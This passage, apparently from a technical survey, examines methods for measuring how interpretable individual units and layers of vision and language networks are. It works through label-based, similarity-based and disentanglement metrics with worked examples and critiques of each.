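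The extra formulas reveal responses that the highest activations miss. Mu and Andreas judged channels by their highest activations alone and called 31% of their sample polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels across all five ranges and found that about 85% were. One channel responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as the activation rose. Part of the increase comes from the stricter test, since a channel now has to pass in five ranges, some of which have default formulas.

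### Words from a vision-language model

Logical formulas can only recombine labels that annotators have already drawn. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no drawn labels because it uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and text belong together.

The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP gives every pair of image and word a similarity value. For each channel, one then records the average of its activation map on every image. The channel's label is the word t with the highest value of

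log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where B stands for the images that activate the channel strongly and λ is a chosen weight. The second term penalises words that fit almost any image. In the version that worked best, images belong to B to varying degrees, which avoids a sharp threshold.

To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used output units of a ResNet-50, where the correct answer is the name of the class. They compared the chosen word with the class name by means of a language model that measures similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. They varied the images and the words while the network stayed the same:

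| Probing images | List of words | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden's labels | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | the ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny images of 100 kinds of thing) | 20,000 words | 0.37 |

Network Dissection, using Broden's images and labels, reached 0.30. The best result came from a list of labels that included the correct ones, but nobody knows the correct labels for a hidden channel. With a list of 20,000 words, the dog-and-cat channel might well get the label "pets", but a channel for vertical rails still needs a phrase rather than a single word.

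Because CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map, it doesn't test whether the channel fires in the right place. It always returns a best word, so users need a separate rule to decide whether a channel matches anything. It also relies on CLIP to identify what an image shows, so CLIP's mistakes can look like properties of the channel.

### Masks for any word

A newer approach recovers where each concept appears in the image. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model that accepts any list of concepts as text and assigns each pixel to the concept that fits best. These masks replace the human-made ones, and the search for formulas in five ranges of activation is unchanged.

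One study compared human and generated masks on the 512 channels of a scene classifier. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with generated ones. But the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels in that range, compared with 91% in the second-lowest activation range. Two sources of labels can give a layer nearly the same average score and still describe many of its channels differently.

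Some of these differences are harmless, as when one method gives the label "CD player" and the other "video player". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that differences in how finely the two sources divide concepts affect 12% of the labels.

The model assigns every pixel the best concept on the list, so a missing word can have a different effect than it does with human labels. If the list contains "dog" but not "cat", the model may label cats as dogs. The dog-and-cat channel would then have an IoU near 1 for "dog", and the score would not show that the label is too narrow.

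Users can fix a gap in the vocabulary once they notice it. One channel's images showed shops and shop windows, but its best formula consisted of words for brands and trade names, with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, generated new masks and got a higher IoU. The search keeps a suggested word only if it improves the fit, which protects against arbitrary suggestions, but a fair score would still need new images.

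### Testing a label with generated images

Once a method has produced a label, an image generator can supply examples to test it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generated 50 images from each label and recorded the unit's average activation on each. They compared these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, using AUC and a standardised mean activation difference:

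MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

For output units with known classes, the correct label had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks tested, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. So the test easily separates a correct label from an unrelated one.

It is much weaker at telling a correct label from one that is too narrow. The next table uses the 10,000 invented photographs as the control set for the dog-and-cat channel, whose activation is 1 on dogs and cats and 0 elsewhere. Ties count as half, and dogs and cats make up the same share of the generated animals as of the animals in the photographs.

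| Label | Generated images that activate the channel | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 0.975 | 4.4 |
| cat | 100% | 0.975 | 4.4 |
| dog or cat | 100% | 0.975 | 4.4 |
| animal | 25% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

"Dog" scores as well as the correct description because the generated images are an incomplete list of positives. The control set contains another 300 unlabelled dogs, so when the channel fires on a control photograph, the test can't distinguish a correct response to a dog from a mistaken response to a cat. The generated images therefore measure recall, and the errors that go undetected are mainly false positives. The channel that fires on both dogs and traffic lights would score just as high.

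Generated images can also hide false negatives if the generator produces only typical examples. Kopf and colleagues found that prompts for a close-up worked well for objects. A channel that responds only to large dogs in the middle of the picture could pass a test on close-ups while missing most dogs in street scenes. If 80% of the generated "animals" were dogs or cats, the AUC for "animal" would rise from 0.60 to 0.88.

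Kopf and colleagues used their test to compare labelling methods. On a ResNet-50, labels from CLIP-Dissect had an average AUC of 0.95, and those from INVERT, which chooses labels by their AUC, had 0.96. MILAN, which writes captions for a unit's top images, had only 0.44. It often writes phrases such as "white areas", which Kopf and colleagues note are hard for image generators to draw. A low AUC can therefore come from a wrong label or from a correct one that is hard to draw, just as a low IoU can come from a channel that responds to a mix of things or from a vocabulary that lacks the right word.

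### The same network on different images

Changing the probing images can change a label even if the method and the network stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different probing datasets led to very different explanations, and concluded that an explanation may not hold outside the dataset used to produce it.

In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that classifies bird species, for which no suitable human masks were available. When they used ADE20K, a labelled collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, one channel's highest activations matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.33, and "car" reached 0.22. By the standards of Network Dissection, an IoU of 0.33 would indicate an excellent detector, though the network's task has nothing to do with pool tables. The channel may respond to something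 the tables share with the bird photographs, such as a plain green background.

Participants in a user study rated the concepts' relevance to the bird task on a scale from 1 to 5. Concepts from ADE20K averaged 1.5, while those from the open-vocabulary method, which used bird photographs and a list that included species and colours, averaged 4.3. A high IoU on images unsuited to the task therefore does not guarantee a useful label. With AUiC, the best type of bottleneck also changed with the concept set.

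Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in a probing dataset are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network can learn to recognise a bedroom more easily than a pillow, it is doubtful that "pillow" explains how it recognises bedrooms. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This would also remove some low channel scores that reflect a difficult concept more than a tangled channel.

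Longer concept lists are also harder for people to use. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Someone looking up a single channel may cope with a larger vocabulary, but someone trying to understand a whole layer could face hundreds of different words.

### Error margins for a label

Even a good label doesn't tell a user how often the unit fires on something else. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured this for the 64 units in a late layer of a scene classifier. They took labels from a hierarchy of about two million concepts derived from Wikipedia, and collected Google images for each label. They then counted how many images with and without the concept activated the unit:

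| Label | Units | Images with the concept, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% of the unit's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 62 | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| central reservation | 43 | 96% | 85% | 58% |
| skyscraper | 22 | 99% | 55% | 22% |
| skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95% | 29% | 3% |

Unit 43 responds to almost every picture of a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a road, but also to 85% of pictures without one. Requiring all three skyscraper units to be active cuts false alarms from 55% to 29% and loses few of the skyscraper pictures, as one would expect if the network uses a distributed code.

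Dalal and colleagues call the share of images without the concept that still activate a unit its error margin. They interpret the 12% for "buffet" to mean that, when unit 62's activation exceeds a fifth of its maximum, at most about 12% of detections are wrong. But the 12% is a share of the images without a buffet, so the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet, the unit detects at most 84 of them and fires on about 1,225 others, so over 93% of its detections are wrong.

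A margin measured on one collection also does not necessarily hold on another. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying people to add missing labels. They expected fewer false alarms than on the Google images and reported a significant drop in 72 of 132 comparisons. For "central reservation", the false-alarm rate above a fifth of the maximum activation fell from 58% to 34%, but for "buffet" it rose from 12% to 26%.

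## Scoring a channel without a list of concepts

In Mu and Andreas's work, a channel for vertical rails got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Someone who looks at the photographs that activate this channel can probably tell whether a new one will activate it too, even without a word for what the photographs share. Some researchers therefore score a channel without a list of concepts, by how well a person or a model can predict its activations or by how similar the images that activate it are.

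### Choosing between two images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine image models using a prediction task. A participant sees nine photographs that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the new photograph that better fits the strongly activating set. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. In a second version, the 18 reference images are synthetic, generated by an optimiser to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible.

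They chose the nine models to separate several possible influences:

| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| size | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| type of building block | the transformer ViT-B and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B |
| training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 1 million ImageNet photographs, and CLIP versions trained on 400 million images |
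| robustness | ResNet-50 and a version that resists small, deliberately misleading changes to the image |

Over 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. About 76,000 answers passed the quality checks, leaving 30 for each unit in every version of the task that included it.

With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, were slightly harder to interpret. Models with more parameters or more training data were not easier to interpret. Synthetic images helped participants less than photographs did for every model tested with both.

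Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points between two models, the smallest difference they considered practically relevant. Scaling could therefore have had a smaller effect that the study missed. Scores for single units are noisier. With 30 answers, the score for a unit that people get right 80% of the time has a standard error of 7 points.

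They also looked for properties of the activations that would predict which units people find easy to understand. Units with a compact peak in their activation map were no easier than units with spread-out activations, and units that fire rarely were no easier than units that fire often. These results suggest that people can understand a channel even if it doesn't trace a neat region, though they don't test IoU directly.

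### How quickly the understanding runs out

In the main experiment, a unit's strongly activating reference and test images all come from the 200 photographs that activate it most, out of about 1.3 million in the ImageNet training set. Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit would probably score very well in this experiment, although its top images include only a small share of the dataset's monarchs.

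Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, using test photographs with less extreme activations and the same kind of references. In the easiest new condition, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, roughly the 13,000th most activating of 1.3 million photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. It often fell as much for units that people had understood well in the original task as for the others.

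A unit may respond to different things at different strengths, in which case the references no longer apply. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations of the units they inspected form a single smooth distribution without separate peaks. That is weak evidence, because a unit can respond to different content at different strengths without producing separate peaks. La Rosa and colleagues found many channels whose best label changed from one range of activation to the next. The top images describe only a small part of what these units do, whether the participants misunderstood the units or the units behave differently at lower activations.

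### A similarity model in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people, to produce the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

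Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the nine strongly and the nine weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two test images. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image q and the images in E. Each test image then gets a value for how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

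where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how fast p approaches certainty. The MIS is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

Zimmermann and colleagues fitted α, the only free parameter, to the human scores of 5% of the units and report a value of 0.16. This value fits their results only if one divides the difference in brackets by α. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the difference cannot exceed 4. Multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the MIS to 0.65, but some units score 0.99.

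The similarities in this example are invented, and α is a divisor. One unit responds to dogs, and the other responds equally to dogs and traffic lights. For both units, the strongly activating test image shows a dog.

| Unit | q⁺ to E⁺ | q⁺ to E⁻ | q⁻ to E⁺ | q⁻ to E⁻ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| dogs and traffic lights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.87 |

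Half of the mixed unit's references show traffic lights, which lowers the dog's average similarity to the references from 0.6 to 0.4, but the dog still fits the strong references better than the weak ones. A person would also match it to the strong references easily, because a few dogs among them are enough. The task therefore only mildly penalises a unit for mixing unrelated concepts.

### Agreement with people

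The MIS correlates at 0.80 with the human scores of single units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise in the human scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the MIS on units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet rated. They picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. Participants found the high-MIS units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-MIS units harder. The correlation was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it.

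For whole models the correlation is 0.98, but it comes from 14 averages for only nine models, because two models appear in several settings. If these settings are the easy and hard versions of the task, much of the agreement arises because harder test images are harder for both people and DreamSim. In the easy version alone, most differences between the models were not statistically significant, so there was little for the MIS to predict.

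The choice of similarity model supports this reading:

| Similarity model | Correlation with people, single units | Correlation with people, averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.8 | 0.98 |

LPIPS and DISTS are older similarity models built on simpler networks. LPIPS predicts poorly for single units, but it predicts the averages as well as DreamSim does. A high correlation for averages is therefore weak evidence that a method scores the right units highly.

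### Seventy million units

Scoring a model's units takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They estimate that human tests on this scale would cost over a billion dollars.

The models' average scores range only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every model, and the averages differ mainly because of the worst units. In some models, a separate group of units scores just above 0.5, so the images that activate them strongly are hard to tell apart from those that activate them weakly.

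More accurate models tend to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5 between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS. The 835 models are not independent evidence, because many share an architecture or a training method, but a single ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern during training. Before training, its score was already above chance, and its units seemed to respond largely to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high MIS partly reflects simplicity, and a layer of colour detectors would score well even though it would explain little about how the network recognises a car.

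Within a model, the score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. Units in wider layers also score higher. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation with width is 0.94, but Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it from only five averages, each covering many layers. They also note that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. The trend fits the idea that when a layer has more channels, fewer of them have to represent several concepts each.

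In an exploratory test, sparse autoencoders made little difference to a GoogLeNet layer that already had an average MIS of 0.91. For a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.85, the features of an autoencoder ten times as wide reached up to 0.92.

The average excludes constant units, which give the same output on every image. Most models have few of them, but they make up over 5% of the units in 22 of the 835 models. AUiC, by contrast, counts a silent channel as zero.

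### Comparing the top images with each other

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use only the images that activate a unit most, usually 30 of them, without the weakly activating images or the choice between two photographs. They crop each image to the part that contributed to the activation. A large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2 then turns each crop into a vector, called its embedding. Crops with similar content should have embeddings that point in similar directions.

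The clarity of a unit is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its n crops:

clarity = 1 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

It is 1 if all embeddings point the same way. To measure polysemanticity, one sorts the crops into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each and calculates

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2)

Suppose that two crops of the same kind of thing have a cosine of 0.8, a dog and a cat 0.6, and unrelated things 0.2. If the clustering never splits a kind that it could keep together, units with different top images score as follows:

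| The 30 top crops | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dogs | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 15 dogs, 15 cats | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 27 dogs, 3 traffic lights | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 15 dogs, 15 traffic lights | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 10 cradles, 10 buses, 10 fire escapes | 0.39 | 0.69 |

With "dog" as the only label, IoU could not distinguish a channel that responds to dogs and cats from one that responds to dogs and traffic lights. The polysemanticity score distinguishes them without any labels, because the embedding model places cats nearer to dogs than traffic lights. But three traffic lights among 30 crops raise the score as much as 15 do, so it doesn't measure how mixed a channel is.

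The last row could describe Mu and Andreas's channel for vertical rails. It has the lowest clarity in the table, although a person can see what the images have in common. Cropping the images may raise clarity if it leaves little but the rails. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low for abstract concepts whose examples look unrelated at first glance.

Two further measures compare units with each other. The similarity of two units is the cosine between their average embeddings. A layer's redundancy is the average similarity between each unit and its closest neighbour. Similar units can still serve different functions. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are close in meaning, but a network has to distinguish the two animals.

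Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgement, from studies with more than 218 participants. To test similarity, they showed people three sets of images, two from one unit and one from another, and asked for the odd one out. They kept only 59 of 108 results, dropping those with fewer than 55% correct answers (guessing gives 33%) and those in which the participant's confidence did not fall as expected when the image sets looked more alike. This filter removes careless answers, but it may also remove people who see the images differently. The correlation therefore applies to a selected group, and it varies with the embedding model.

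For units in the second-to-last layer, Dreyer and colleagues found higher clarity in ResNets than in vision transformers, more redundancy in large ResNets and more polysemanticity in a narrow one. Penalising large activations during training improved all the measures. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the units of one network clearer but also more redundant.

Dreyer and colleagues' results on training length appear to conflict with those from the MIS. They found that a ResNet-50 trained more extensively was more accurate and had clearer units than the standard version, whereas the MIS fell with both training and accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues examined one layer in a few models and cropped the images, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over almost all layers and used whole photographs. Longer training could make late units more specific but earlier ones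 harder to understand. Comparing the two measures on the same units would show whether the conflict comes from the networks or the scores, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Consistency beyond the top images

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a consistency score, C², for concepts that part annotations miss, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. The paper's image classifier, also called FaCT, passes its computation through the features of a sparse autoencoder and can trace each feature's activation exactly to the pixels that caused it. C² uses this tracing.

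For a feature k and an image I, one computes a DINOv2 embedding at every pixel and averages these, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the feature's activation. The result, e(I), represents what the feature responded to in that image. If w(I) is the image's share of the feature's total activation, then

consistency(k) = Σ w(I) · w(J) · cos(e(I), e(J)), summed over all I ≠ J

C² is the average consistency of all features minus the consistency of a "random" feature, whose maps highlight arbitrary regions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluate each feature on the top 5% of its activating images, with a minimum of ten. For a feature active on thousands of images, this covers much more of its behaviour than 30 crops do.

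Their random baseline shows why the subtraction matters. Random maps have a consistency of 0.0005 over all of ImageNet, but they average 0.40 within a single class, because even random parts of photographs of the same class resemble each other. A method that finds separate concepts for each class would get 0.40 even if its maps were random. Clarity has no such correction, so a unit that fires on photographs of one class may look clear whichever part of the photograph it responds to.

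The formula also has a small bias against rare features. Because the weights add up to 1 and the sum doesn't pair an image with itself, a feature that is equally active on n images cannot score above 1 − 1/n. This limit hardly matters with a thousand images, but with five, the smallest number allowed, a perfectly consistent feature scores only 0.8.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's features had a C² of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the same type of network without the autoencoder. To compare the score with human opinion, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used 38 volunteers' ratings of how interpretable each feature was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every volunteer, the ranking of features by rating correlated positively with the ranking by consistency. The correlation exceeded 0.4 for 33 volunteers and 0.7 for 20. The researchers had collected the ratings mainly to compare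 FaCT with other methods, and they say a study designed to test the score would be more informative.

How interpretable a unit seems depends partly on how it is displayed. The same volunteers rated early-layer features about half a point higher on average when they could see which pixels had caused the activation. That comparison covers features with an average rating of at most 2.5 without the highlighting, and very low ratings tend to rise a little on a second measurement anyway. Some increases were much larger, such as 2.5 points for a curve detector.

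### Predicting activations from a written explanation

For language models, the usual approach is to have one language model read passages that activate a unit and write a short explanation. The same model or a second one then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. This requires no list of concepts, because the explanation can be any phrase.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts an activation for every token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For example, a neuron fires only on the word "bus", and its explanation is "vehicles":

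| | The | bus | passed | a | parked | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "vehicles" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.63. If the passage ended in "tree" instead of "car", the correlation would be 1 even though the explanation is too broad. So the score depends on whether the test passages include vehicles that don't activate the neuron. Passages chosen for their high activations rarely include any, which is the same bias that top-and-random sampling has.

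Simulation needs many judgements. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a version in which the judge rates how well each token fits the explanation, from 0 to 9. One run on 400 neurons took 4,399 requests averaging 63.7 tokens each, or about 700 ratings per neuron.

Detection scoring only requires the judge to predict whether a whole passage should activate the unit. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI cut costs by a factor of about 150 in its Delphi system by combining detection with open-source judges. This makes it practical to score many thousands of autoencoder features. However, detection gives less detail, because the judge can be right about a passage without identifying which word activates the unit.

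Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested Bills and colleagues' explanations more strictly. They treated an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others, which means perfect recall and precision. Even the highest-confidence explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to represent the concept, and found little or no effect.

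Few explanations would pass an "all and only" test, so some errors are expected. A correlation can be high without meeting that standard and may still be useful for finding units worth a closer look. The intervention results are harder to dismiss because they leave open whether the explained neurons matter for the concept at all. Huang and colleagues also question whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

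### What takes the place of the labels

Without a label list, a channel's score depends on which images the embedding model treats as similar. If DINOv2 or DreamSim places two different textures close together, a unit that responds to both will look consistent. A good object detector will look mixed if the model places two views of the same object far apart. Such flaws in an embedding model are much harder to find than gaps in Broden's vocabulary, which anyone can see by reading the list.

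The judge can also produce high scores regardless of the channel. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares two ways of translating directions inside a language model into lists of words, which an automated method then scores for coherence. The newer translation, the tuned lens, gave more coherent lists for the model's weights, but also for random matrices. Without the random matrices for comparison, the improvement would have looked far larger than it was. Most directions from the model's weights scored no better than random ones, but a minority scored much higher.

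A related check is explanation utility, which Barez and colleagues define as the accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If a judge can guess from ordinary experience that nouns activate a neuron more than "the" and "a" do, part of the simulation score doesn't come from the explanation.

Finally, people may be able to predict a unit's responses without knowing which property it detects. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws and a background of greenery or sky. A participant who thinks the unit detects beaks would still choose the right photograph almost every time, as would one who has no theory and just picks the bird. Pictures of a feather duster and a plucked chicken would help distinguish feathers from these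 other properties, but the test images come from the same extremes of activation as the references and are unlikely to include either. Someone reading a layer channel by channel would need to know which property each channel detects, and they can't learn that from a score near 1.

This gap would matter more if developers trained networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues hope for a version of the MIS that can serve as a training objective, but they warn that training on it could produce models that have excellent scores but are still hard for people to understand.

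## From single channels to a whole layer

Suppose all 100 channels of a layer detect wheels perfectly. The layer's AUiC is 1, the maximum, but someone who reads all 100 activation maps learns only where the wheels are. Counting unique detectors would reveal the duplication, since the total would be one. But that method would still count a channel that mixes two concepts as a detector, and it would miss a concept that exists only in a combination of channels. Judging a whole layer requires knowing both how many concepts each channel carries and how many channels each concept occupies.

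### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed separate scores for these properties. Their method needs inputs whose concepts are known exactly, such as computer-generated images. For each of K concepts, they train a regressor to predict the concept from all N units of a layer. The regressor also gives R_ij, the importance of unit i in predicting concept j.

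Disentanglement describes a unit. Dividing the unit's importances by their sum gives shares P_ij that add up to 1 over the concepts, and

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij · log_K P_ij

This is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. It is 1 if the unit matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

Completeness describes a concept. Here the shares Q_ij add up to 1 over the units, and

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij · log_N Q_ij

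It is 1 if a single unit predicts the concept and 0 if all units contribute equally.

The following importances for five channels and three concepts are invented:

| | wheel | road | car | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Channel 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Channel 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Channel 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | |

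Channel 1's disentanglement is 1 + 0.9 · log₃ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₃ 0.1 = 1 − 0.086 − 0.210 = 0.70. The completeness of "car" is 1 + log₅(1/3) = 0.32, though the same three channels in a layer of 1,024 would give 0.84. The layer's disentanglement is 0.80, an average that weights each channel by its share of the total importance so that unused channels don't count. Average completeness is 0.64.

Channels 3, 4 and 5 have perfect disentanglement, yet "car" has low completeness. The score doesn't show whether each of the three detects cars perfectly, making two superfluous, or each contributes a part that is useless without the others. If the channels are exact copies, completeness also depends on the regressor, because a sparse linear one may put all its weight on one copy and raise completeness to 1.

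Both scores use only relative importances, so a layer that barely predicts any concept could still score 1 on both. Informativeness detects this by measuring the regressor's prediction error. A lower error means the layer holds more information about the concept.

Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on rendered teapots with five known properties: two viewing angles and three colour values. They compared principal components analysis (PCA), a linear method, with three neural image models, each with ten units. Their regressors were the lasso (linear, with few non-zero weights) and the random forest (an average of decision trees).

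| | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN leads clearly on disentanglement with the lasso, but by only 0.01 with the forest. Switching from the lasso to the forest also moves it from first place to third on prediction error. A comparison of layers therefore also depends on how powerful the regressor is. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later turned this dependence into a score called explicitness, which measures how easily a regressor can use the layer, and added another score for the layer's size.

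Some concepts cannot fit into one unit without distortion. The teapot's viewing angle is circular, so 359° and 1° are almost the same view, but a single number would put them at opposite ends. Using two units, for the sine and cosine of the angle, solves this problem but lowers completeness. InfoGAN used three units for this angle, and the other models used more. Low completeness can therefore result from the structure of the concept rather than a flaw in how the network represents it.

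Eastwood and Williams also note that the disentanglement and completeness scores become invalid when the data depend on a linear combination of properties whose joint distribution is the same in every direction. The data then give no basis for choosing one set of axes over a rotated one, so both scores depend on an arbitrary rotation, though informativeness remains valid.

### Four concepts in a language model

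Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied these scores to sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained autoencoders of several designs on the models' activations.

All designs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, unlike the models' original activations, but their completeness was low. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it could use about ten features. Someone looking for "past tense" would therefore find many features that respond to tense and little else, but no single feature that covers it.

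High disentanglement is easier to achieve here because the test has only four concepts. A feature that responds to both science and days of the week would still score 1, because days of the week aren't on the list. So missing labels raise disentanglement, but they lower the IoU of a channel whose concept is unlabeled.

Mueller and colleagues also computed the mean correlation coefficient, which averages the correlation between each concept and its best-matching feature. Linear classifiers trained on the labels scored clearly better than the autoencoders unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. The autoencoders thus contained nearly all the information about the concepts, but their best single features represented it less well than directions trained on the labels.

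### Learning a combination for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much single channels of an image network leave out. They start from Network Dissection's yes-or-no maps, with the same top-0.5% threshold T_k on the activations a_k of each channel k. For each concept they learn one weight w_k per channel and predict the concept wherever

σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[a_k > T_k]) > ½

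The sigmoid σ exceeds ½ only where the weighted sum is positive. Fong and Vedaldi learn the weights on training images, use the same images to choose the best single channel, and then compare the weighted combination with that channel on other images.

They also ran a classification test that asks only whether an image shows the concept. It uses each channel's average activation without a threshold, and half of the validation images show the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel of AlexNet:

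| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the concept (682 concepts) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying the image (1,189 concepts) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images, where the many weights overfit, or very small objects.

For colours, the combination's IoU was up to four times that of the best single channel. Much of this gain could come from the threshold, which limits a single channel's IoU for an average colour to about 0.055. Twenty channels together can fire on up to 10% of the pixels, enough to cover such a colour. Consistent with this, performance in conv5 peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

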